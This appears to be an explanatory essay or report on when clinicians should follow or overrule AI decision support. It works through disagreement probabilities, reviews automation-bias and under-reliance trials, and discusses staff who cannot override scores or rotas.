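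The result is still relevant to how deference starts, because these participants had never seen the AI be right about anything. A few sentences of justification seem to have had some of the effect that a long record of correct advice has on a hospital ward. In the interviews, people described the AI that gave reasons as rational and aware of moral norms, but lacking empathy. This fits the view that people defer because they think a system is superior, although giving reasons could also have made the AI seem more human.

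### Who is probably right when the doctor and the system disagree

With a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, one can calculate how often deferring would be correct. Let *a* be the probability that the system is right and *c* the probability that the clinician is right, and assume for now that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the system is:

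P(system right given disagreement) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + c(1 − a)]

The numerator is the probability that the system is right and the clinician wrong. The denominator adds the probability of the reverse, and so covers every disagreement. For a system that is right 95 percent of the time and a doctor who is right 85 percent of the time, the expected results for 2,000 patients are:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
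|---|---|---|
| System right | 1,615 | 285 |
| System wrong | 85 | 15 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 370 patients, and the system is right about 285 of them, or 77 percent. A doctor with no other information should follow the system.

Doctors usually have other information about the case, however. Suppose the patient has a drug reaction that looks like sepsis, and the doctor has seen this reaction often enough to be right 98 percent of the time in such cases. The probability that the system is right when the two disagree then falls to 28 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the doctor is no more accurate than usual but the system is only 70 percent accurate for this kind of patient, perhaps because its developers had data on few similar patients. The system's overall accuracy is the same in all three calculations, so it isn't enough to determine who is more likely to be right in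 an individual disagreement.

Doctors can easily persuade themselves that a case is special, though. In the table, a doctor who always follows the system is right about 1,900 patients, and one who overrules it whenever they disagree is right about 1,700. A doctor who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements is right about 1,800, and one who overruled it only when it was wrong would be right about 1,985. Overruling the system therefore beats following it only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Few doctors know how often their overrides are correct, but a hospital could work it out by recording each override and what happened to the patient.

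### Shared errors, rare conditions and unequal harms

A doctor's errors and a system's errors are often not independent. A blurred scan or a mistyped blood result can mislead both, and a system trained on doctors' past diagnoses may have learned their mistakes. The doctor may also have read the recommendation before examining the patient.

Suppose the overall accuracies stay the same, but the doctor and the system both misjudge the same 80 of the 2,000 patients instead of the same 15. They now disagree about only 240 patients, and the system is right about 220 of them, or 92 percent. Shared errors thus strengthen the case for following the more accurate party in a disagreement. But they make agreement less reassuring, because when the doctor and the system agree, they are now wrong about 4.5 percent of the time, up from 0.9 percent. A doctor who takes the system's agreement as independent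 confirmation will be too confident.

The figure of 77 percent is also an average of two kinds of disagreement, which can be very different if the condition is rare. The next table shows the probability that the patient has sepsis, assuming independent errors and that the doctor and the system are each as accurate with sick patients as with healthy ones:

| | Half of patients have sepsis | One in ten has sepsis |
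|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor suspects sepsis | 23% | 3% |
| Only the system flags sepsis | 77% | 27% |

On a ward where one patient in ten has sepsis, a system that is right 95 percent of the time will usually be wrong when it flags a patient whom a reliable doctor considers free of sepsis. So few of those patients have sepsis that even a small rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones.

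Even so, the doctor should not necessarily dismiss the flag, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. If it is ten times as bad, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of sepsis is above about 9 percent. The doctor should then treat the patient with a 27 percent chance of sepsis, even though the system's flag is probably wrong. On a ward where half of the patients have sepsis, a doctor who suspects it when the system does not should also treat a patient with a 23 percent chance, despite the system probably being right. The doctor often has a third option, such as repeating a blood test, which may be better than acting on either opinion.

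### The case for following the system

The calculations so far cover disagreement between one doctor and one system, but hospitals also have to deal with doctors who disagree with one another. Morris, Stagg and colleagues (2021) report in *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols* that patients receive recommended care only about half the time, and that even specialists who claim to follow the best evidence do so inconsistently.

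Morris and colleagues object only to unwarranted variation, which has no basis in evidence or in what the patient wants. For example, one doctor may aim for a lower blood sugar than another out of habit, so the patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. A doctor who departs from usual practice because of new evidence or a patient's wishes is making a warranted exception, and such exceptions can lead to discoveries.

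Ordinary guidelines often fail to prevent this because they are too vague. One protocol for ventilating patients with severe lung injury calls for the least pressure and air volume needed for "acceptable gas exchange", so two doctors can follow it and choose different settings. Morris and colleagues developed computer protocols that take the patient's latest measurements and return a specific instruction. Each decision usually depends on only one to three measurements, but a full protocol may contain thousands of rules, far more than anyone could keep in mind at a bedside. Because the instructions depend on each patient's measurements, treatment can be consistent without being the same for everyone.

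Clinicians followed about 95 percent of these instructions, compared with 15 to 40 percent for conventional guidelines and similar programmes. When intensive-care units in three American states and Singapore adopted the same blood-sugar protocol, the differences between their results disappeared. Nurses and doctors at one centre wanted to keep the protocol after the study, even though they had to enter the data twice to use it.

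Morris and colleagues, many of whom helped develop the protocols, attribute this compliance to early evidence of good results and to the clinicians' belief that the instructions were accurate and trustworthy. Friedman and Kahn expected good performance to produce trust in the same way. Unlike APACHE, the protocols became part of routine care. Over about three decades, one of them generated roughly two million instructions for about 22,000 patients. But clinicians declined about one instruction in 20, and the compliance figures do not show whether they felt unable to decline more.

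The protocols are also evidence against part of Lack and colleagues' argument. Clinicians nearly always follow the recommendation of a box that displays an insulin dose, even though it has none of the human-like features of a language model. People evidently do not need to see software as a thinker to follow it on a narrow question. Human-like presentation may matter more for open-ended questions, such as whether to continue treatment.

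High compliance does not show that advice is good. Morris and colleagues point out that their blood-sugar results show that treatment was consistent, not that the target was correct. If a target is wrong, a protocol that everyone follows will spread the error to every unit. But consistent treatment also makes such errors easier to find, because researchers can compare one rule with another without guessing what each doctor did. Other researchers reused the blood-sugar data to test a competing protocol and concluded that it would probably have produced better results.

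Decision support can also reduce departures from guidelines in diagnosis. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, had 24 British breast-cancer clinicians assess cases with and without a computer system. They departed from the guidelines 60 times out of a possible 120 without the system and 16 times with it. The study counted departures, some of which may have been good decisions. Clinicians may also be recorded as departing from a guideline they followed. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* found that one hospital protocol for taking patients off ventilators fitted so poorly with how staff worked that they had to take extra steps to get credit for having followed it.

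The argument for following a system is stronger where unaided judgment is worse. Morris, Horvat and colleagues (2022), in *Computer clinical decision support that automates personalized clinical care*, note that clinicians in poorly served areas often lack the training or the means to apply advanced guidelines. In the formula, such a clinician has a lower *c*, so the system is more likely to be right when they disagree. They also concede that evidence-based guidelines cover only a small fraction of the care that clinicians deliver, so there may be no validated protocol for the rest.

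Fair comparisons in which AI outperformed physicians would also support deference, but Lack and colleagues consider the evidence inadequate. They cite a systematic review of studies presented as evidence that AI performs better than clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could support that conclusion. In some, the clinicians had only the information given to the AI, whereas doctors at work can also examine patients and ask them questions. The review is weak evidence against current language models, because Lack and colleagues use it to criticise an earlier generation of programs, which mostly performed a single task. But it does show that hospitals should check whether the doctors in any comparison were working as they normally do.

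### The case for a right to disagree

If the system is usually right, a doctor who disagrees with it might reasonably have to explain why, but the system may give no reasons for the doctor to dispute. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, argue that machine learning may make diagnosis more accurate but also makes it harder to assess how reliable a given diagnosis is. In their view, this uncertainty can undermine clinicians' epistemic authority. A radiologist who disagrees with a colleague can ask which shadow on the scan worried them. If the system returns only the word "malignant", the radiologist cannot tell whether it detected something they had missed or made a mistake.

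Grote and Berens also suggest that algorithms may change what counts as sufficient evidence for a diagnosis. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, have a related worry about cases where the physician and the system reach different diagnoses although neither is at fault. If nobody has settled what the physician should do in such cases, the burden of proof may shift to the physician. Kempt and colleagues therefore try to set out conditions for "meaningful disagreement" that let the physician remain morally responsible as software takes on more of the work. They draw on the idea of meaningful human control over autonomous systems.

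A hospital can fairly ask doctors for some justification when they overrule a system that is right in 77 percent of disagreements. But it should then tell them how accurate the system is for different kinds of patients. Without those figures, a doctor cannot argue that a case is among the 23 percent where the system is wrong, so the right to disagree has little practical value.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose another approach for diagnostic AI, which they call a rule of disagreement. If the physician and the system agree, the physician's diagnosis stands, and if they disagree, a second physician gives an opinion. With the accuracies used above, about one patient in five would need a second physician. If that physician is also 85 percent accurate, an opinion against the system lowers the probability that the system is right from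 77 to 37 percent, and an opinion in its favor raises it to 95 percent.

These figures assume that the two physicians make independent errors, which is unlikely if they trained together or if the second knows the first one's opinion. The rule also doesn't help when the physician and the system agree on the wrong answer. This happens more often when the two tend to make the same errors or when the physician has read the system's diagnosis first.

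A hospital could combine the two opinions instead of choosing between them. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which the doctor and the algorithm each assign probabilities to the possible diagnoses, and the hospital averages them. If the doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 30 percent and the algorithm puts it at 80 percent, the combined figure is 55 percent. Unlike pre-emption, this method always gives the doctor's judgement some weight. But equal weighting reduces accuracy when one party is much better than the other, and it counts the same evidence twice if both relied on the same scan.

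*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues that no single procedure fits every disagreement, and that disagreements can be a valuable source of knowledge. For example, a doctor and a system may disagree because the system did not receive the latest blood test, because they interpret the same test differently, or because their recommendations serve different goals for the patient. The doctor can resolve the first disagreement by entering the missing result. Evidence about accuracy can help resolve the second, but it can't resolve a difference in goals.

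Doctors who are free to refuse advice may still use that freedom badly. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support (2021)* discusses evidence that recommendations meant to make treatment safer sometimes made it less safe. Doctors can experience advice as an attempt to control them and react by doing something else, even though they were free to dismiss it. The system influences a doctor who rejects good advice to feel independent as much as one who accepts bad advice without thinking.

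### Patients' values

Accuracy matters only when a question has a correct answer, and many treatment decisions also depend on what the patient wants. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of prostate cancer, which has high survival rates and several treatments. Drugs, surgery and radiation differ in their likely effects on urinary, bowel and sexual function. Two men with identical tumours could reasonably choose different treatments, and even perfect predictions of every side effect would not show which mattered most to each man.

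A system that ranks treatments has to give some weight to their effects. McDougall, in *Computer knows best?* (2019), considers IBM's Watson for Oncology, which generated treatment recommendations for cancer patients. McDougall worries that such a system may contain fixed, hidden value judgements. Over several decades, medicine has moved away from the idea that the doctor knows best and towards decisions that doctors and patients share. A ranking that looks like a medical finding could bring back the old attitude, with the computer in the doctor's place.

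Patients can hardly correct for a value judgement they do not know about, even if the system only advises and they and their doctor are free to choose a lower-ranked treatment. The way accurate facts are presented can also affect a choice. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* cites an experiment in which most physicians preferred surgery to radiation when they read that 90 percent of patients survived surgery, but only half preferred it when they read that 10 percent died.

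McDougall also thinks that such systems could help patients take part in decisions if designers made them responsive to different goals. A man with prostate cancer could enter how he would weigh a slightly better chance of survival against the risk of incontinence, and the system could then show how his answer changed the ranking of treatments. If he and his doctor still chose the second-ranked treatment, they would be overruling the recommendation without disputing any of the system's predictions.

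## What happens when the recommendation is wrong

Following a system that is usually right is safer if users still catch some of its mistakes. A hospital cannot tell whether its staff catch mistakes just by counting how often they accept the system's recommendations.

Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and a doctor follows 88 of those and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. The doctor agrees with the system 95 percent of the time but catches only 3 errors in 10. Other doctors could have the same acceptance rate with very different results. The table assumes a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one:

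| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 88 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 95% | 91 |
| Doctor B | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95% | 95 |
| Doctor C | 85 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 95% | 85 |

Someone who always followed the system would make 90 correct decisions. Doctor A does slightly better, and doctor C does worse because all five of doctor C's overrides were mistakes.

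Measuring calibrated reliance takes two figures, the share of right advice that users follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject. The second is hard to estimate for a good system because it makes so few errors. If users catch 3 errors out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. Researchers often plant errors to get around this, but that makes the system in the experiment much less reliable than one a hospital would buy.

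Agreement with wrong advice also doesn't prove that the advice had any influence, since the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), a study of software for lung cancer, deals with this by sorting oncologists' mistakes into four kinds:

| Name of the error | System | Doctor's first opinion | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
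| False conflict | Wrong | Right | Gives way to the system |
| False confirmation | Wrong | Wrong | Keeps the first opinion |
| True conflict | Right | Wrong | Keeps the first opinion |
| True confirmation | Right | Right | Switches to a wrong answer |

False conflict errors are the clearest sign that doctors rely too much on the system's advice, and true conflict errors are the clearest sign that they rely on it too little. To tell the two apart, researchers must either record what doctors thought before they saw the advice or include a comparison group that never saw it.

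### Early experiments

Psychologists studied these mistakes in simulated flight tasks in the 1990s. Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they sometimes followed its prompts even when fully accurate instruments contradicted them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, discusses a much-cited experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

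Experience evidently helped, though even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so the 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists may partly reflect help from right suggestions and overstate the harm from wrong ones.

Omission errors also occur in medical imaging, where Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. The radiologist can still examine the whole image, just as a nurse can still examine the patient when a sepsis alert fails to go off.

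### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of whether doctors who have learned about the weaknesses of language models resist the models' mistakes. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

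Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got its unmodified recommendations, and the others got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

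Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the share of cases in which physicians put the right diagnosis first, from 90.5 to 76.1 percent.

The 14 points are an average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in the other three, physicians lost about 28 points in each case with an error. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70 percent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it were unaffected, those who did lost about 40 points in each case with an error.

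A hospital couldn't expect a loss of 14 points from using such a system, because few real systems are wrong half the time. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong and each error still caused a loss of 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points. Each error could well cause a larger loss in practice, however, since doctors who rarely see the system fail have less reason to check it.

The course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. Warnings attached to individual recommendations may do more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), physicians who received them scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

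### Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi's result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. Physicians who read the same mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might do just as badly. The problem would still be real, but it would be misleading to call it "automation bias", and teaching doctors to distrust computers would be the wrong remedy.

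The trial's design cannot test this objection. The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes recommendations with and without errors, all from ChatGPT. To test it, researchers would need two more groups who read the same two sets of recommendations word for word but believe an experienced colleague wrote them.

If the errors lower physicians' scores by 14 points whether the physicians think the advice comes from ChatGPT or from a colleague, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If the errors lower scores by 14 points when physicians think the advice is ChatGPT's but by 5 when they think it is a colleague's, the belief that a computer wrote the advice accounts for 9 of the 14 points. Estimating the effect of the source as precisely as Qazi and colleagues estimated the effect of the errors would take about four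 times as many physicians, or 176, because comparing two differences is less precise than measuring one.

The 14-point difference doesn't show whether physicians do worse with flawed advice than with none, because those with error-free advice may have done better than they would have unaided. The mammography experiment has the same limitation. Adding a group with no advice would answer the question.

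Some evidence from outside medicine favours the objection. In the Russian experiment on moral dilemmas, the influence of an AI that gave reasons did not differ significantly from that of a group of people, but the experiment was small and its scoring was hard to interpret.

Even if the objection is correct, wrong advice from widely used software can do more damage than a colleague's, because it reaches every hospital that uses the software, just as a wrong target in a shared protocol would.

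### Failing to learn from patients' recoveries

In Qazi's trial, physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right. Doctors on a ward see what happens to their patients, which ought to help them notice when a system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people, recruited online, who said they were practising doctors.

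The participants imagined treating a rare, fictional disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

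In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70 percent recovered either way. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates:

| | Labelled "high sensitivity" | Labelled "low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
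|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The label changed whom the participants treated, and they still believed it after 60 patients. When the drug worked, this harmed the patients labelled "low sensitivity". A typical participant left about 13 of those 30 patients untreated, and six or seven of the untreated patients did not recover but would have with the drug. The participants' average rating of the drug for this group was almost exactly right, so they withheld a treatment they judged moderately effective.

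Part of the explanation may be that the participants' own decisions made the label look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. A participant who compared total recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. The correct comparison was between the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

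Even a participant who made the correct comparison had limited evidence. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more by chance alone about one time in three. A doctor who started out confident in the classification could reasonably have continued to think it might be useful.

This excuse is weaker for the useless drug. A typical participant withheld it from about 19 "low sensitivity" patients and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. Yet participants rated the drug as moderately effective for this group. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened without it, whether or not an AI is involved, so this mistake is not good evidence of deference to software.

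Vinas and colleagues concede that following the label may have been sensible. The participants knew nothing else about the disease, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the system had been validated, and many may have assumed it had. Real doctors would also have a patient's history and test results.

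Neither experiment included patients without labels or labels from a human expert, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here as well. An earlier version of the task, which did not explicitly attribute the classification to an AI, produced the same pattern among ordinary internet users. This suggests that people may trust a confident label whatever its source. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable also did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did.

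### Wrong suggestions during a consultation

A system that makes suggestions while the doctor is still talking to the patient could influence the doctor's questions as well as the final diagnosis. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied such a system in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a language model that played patients from written descriptions of deliberately difficult cases.

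In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with short reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120 it worked in the background, and the doctor saw nothing. This provides the comparison that the mammography experiment and Qazi's trial lack, because it shows how often doctors reach the assistant's wrong answer without seeing it:

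| Doctor's first diagnosis | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a correct suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors in the hidden group, who saw no suggestions, made the same mistakes as the assistant 40 percent of the time, presumably because misleading symptoms misled them too. This suggests that the doctors who saw the wrong suggestions would have made many of their 29 matching errors anyway. Their rate of matching errors was 57 percent, about 17 points higher than in the hidden group, but the difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the data are compatible with anything from a small reduction in matching errors to an increase of 37 points.

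Showing doctors the assistant's suggestions increased their agreement with correct ones by 17.6 points and with wrong ones by 16.5. If these estimates are roughly right, the doctors moved towards the assistant's answer by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. They showed little ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and benefited on balance because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

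The totals also imply that doctors got the first diagnosis right in 6 of the 51 cases where they saw a wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of the 47 where the wrong suggestion was hidden from them. This assumes that whenever the doctor and the assistant were both correct, their diagnoses were counted as matching. The difference suggests that seeing a wrong suggestion led some doctors to abandon a right answer or kept them from reaching one.

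Overall, though, the assistant helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the right one was on the list in 74.6 percent of consultations with suggestions and 62.3 percent without. Nearly all the benefit came from the harder cases. Accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter and fell by 8 in the easiest. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how badly the unaided doctors did. A case those doctors got wrong by bad luck would count as hard and then seem to improve with help.

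The doctors without suggestions could not look anything up or ask a colleague, as they could in real practice, so the comparison favours the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. On the other hand, the assistant used GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, and it was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. A better model would mislead doctors less often, but nothing in the study suggests that doctors would get better at spotting the remaining errors.

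### Ignoring correct advice

Users can also do harm by rejecting advice that is right. The best-known example is drug alerts in prescribing software, which warn doctors about possible interactions, allergies and unusual doses. Doctors dismiss many of these alerts, often within seconds. After enough irrelevant alerts, people pay less attention to all of them, which is known as alert fatigue.

A high dismissal rate is as ambiguous as a high acceptance rate. Suppose 5 of 100 drug alerts matter and a doctor dismisses 92. If the 8 the doctor acts on include all 5 that matter, the doctor is filtering the alerts well. If they include none, the alerts are useless to that doctor's patients. To find out which is true, a hospital has to check what happened to patients after the dismissals.

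Staff are sometimes right to give a recommendation little weight. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use that had an area under the curve of only 0.63 when independent researchers tested it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. APACHE II's predictions of death scored 0.863.

Making an alert more acceptable is therefore not an improvement in itself. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that emergency department clinicians accepted a sepsis warning more readily after developers added a language model to the system, with no delay in giving antibiotics. This is good news if the language model removed false alarms, but less so if it only made the same alarms more persuasive.

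A trial in Kenya provides better evidence of under-reliance, because experts judged both the advice and what clinicians did with it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half had an assistant in their record system that checked what they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a critical concern about the diagnosis or treatment.

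A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They considered the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, unsafe or inappropriate in 42, and in between in 40. The clinical officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved safe and appropriate advice, because only 82 alerts were rated otherwise.

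The panel worked from records, and an officer who had talked to the patient may sometimes have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 634 cases. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that people simply trust computers. These clinicians were busy, had less training than doctors, and received mostly good advice without having to ask for it, but they followed it in full less than a fifth of the time.

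Across the whole trial of 9,691 patients, the assistant did not significantly reduce treatment failures, and about 2 percent of patients in each group had one. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use of the advice may have hidden some of its benefit. Failures were also so rare that the trial could not rule out a modest improvement. Clinical officers with the assistant did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

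Advice has no effect if nobody opens it. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system of several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent of opportunities over the study.

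Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28 percent. A doctor with a 50 percent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a chance of about 21 percent after four hours and 7 percent after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, though queues may also grow later in a shift. Doctors used the software more when handling radiology consultations, so they had not rejected it altogether.

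Tired doctors in this trial seem to have stopped looking at the computer's answer, although people often expect them to be the most likely to accept it without checking. SHAKED required an extra step, so ignoring it was easier, which may explain the difference. When a recommendation is already on the screen and one click accepts it, the same fatigue could lead to more acceptance.

Doctors who do open a system may still get little from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of American physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked on written cases. According to the account of the trial in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, which was not a significant difference.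 The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The physicians may have seen good answers and rejected them, which would be under-reliance, or they may have asked the model poor questions and received worse answers than the researchers did. The scores are consistent with both explanations. In Qazi's trial, the physicians received ready-made recommendations, so the quality of their questions could not affect the advice.

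### Advice that improved decisions

The strongest evidence that advice can help comes from tasks in which the software points to something the doctor can then examine. In a Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower.

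This trial also provides a check on omission errors. If radiologists had overlooked cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have caused symptoms between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI did, but not enough to outweigh the gains. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

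Software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy has similar benefits. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small. A doctor can look at a highlighted spot for a few seconds and decide whether it is a growth, but has no similarly quick way to check a recommendation to continue ventilation for another week.

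Based on Goh's trial, Sánchez concludes that AI support has improved detection but not open-ended diagnosis. The Madrid consultations now count against the claim about diagnosis, at least for difficult cases. So does a small Japanese study reviewed in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), in which 20 resident physicians were right 56.1 percent of the time with AI and 39.3 percent without it.

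The same review finds better results for systems that hospitals built into their routines than for those that only displayed alerts. In one American study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38 percent lower with decision support. Another study used predictions to prompt clinicians to talk to seriously ill patients about their wishes, and the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4 to 13.5 percent. This is a more modest use of prognosis than the one Friedman and Kahn feared, since the software recommended only a conversation, and patients and clinicians decided its outcome.

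Doctors with access to AI do not always copy it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that the specialists had not adopted its assessments directly. However, the notes would not reveal the chatbot's influence on a specialist who agreed with it, and if specialists occasionally copied a wrong suggestion, this would hardly show up in a comparison of all the notes.

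Triage nurses, who decide which emergency patients need attention first, also seem to benefit. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reports on a hospital decision-support system that Taylor and colleagues evaluated. With it, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

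Some hospitals have stopped staff from ignoring alerts by making the response automatic. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes an alert studied by Nahass and colleagues that summons a team of specialists when a patient's predicted risk is high. After its introduction, fewer inpatients died and the team was busier. This does not prove that the alert saved lives, since other aspects of care may have improved at the same time. Ward nurses can no longer decide against calling the team, but its members still examine the patient and can conclude that the alert was wrong.

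## Obstacles to overruling in the workplace

A user who spots a mistake in a recommendation still needs a way to correct it. Suppose a nurse thinks the software has rated a patient's risk far too low. The nurse may have no permission to change the rating, or no time to argue about it. The hospital may require a written reason for changing the rating but not for keeping it, or a senior colleague may have already accepted the rating. These obstacles can stop even someone who doesn't trust the software.

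### Scores and rotas that nurses cannot change

In 2024 the union National Nurses United surveyed American nurses about AI at work. Among nurses whose workplaces use automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40 percent said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement, according to Advisory Board (2024). Tone Madison, a Wisconsin news site, reports that about half of the respondents worked where software rates acuity (how much care each patient needs). About two-thirds said the ratings did not match their own assessments, and almost a third said they could not override the system. The union campaigns against much of this technology and its members may not be typical, so the percentages may not be accurate for nurses in general.

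Staff who cannot edit a score may still be able to act against it. A nurse who thinks a patient is sicker than predicted can check on the patient more often and call a doctor. An acuity rating is harder to work around if the hospital uses it to decide how many nurses a ward needs. A rating that is too low may leave the ward a nurse short all night, even if the staff disagree with it.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a nurse called Susan working a shift she had asked not to work. She has spent the week trying and failing to find someone who can override the AI scheduling system. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story is evidence that nurses describe such problems, but not of how many hospitals have a rota that nobody can change. Wells and Park also held focus groups with nurses. They conclude that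 hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

Susan has more say over the software's clinical output than over her own working hours. In the story, she checks AI-written patient summaries and AI-generated orders for errors and suggests corrections, but her rota takes effect without her agreement.

### The Patriot operators' veto

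In Cummings's example of the Patriot missile system, the operators seem simply to have had too little time to overrule the computer. They had ten seconds to veto its solution, a figure she took from a 2003 Army report. The official British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The figures could both be right if the ten seconds began when the computer was ready to fire and the minute began with the first warning, but neither account settles this.

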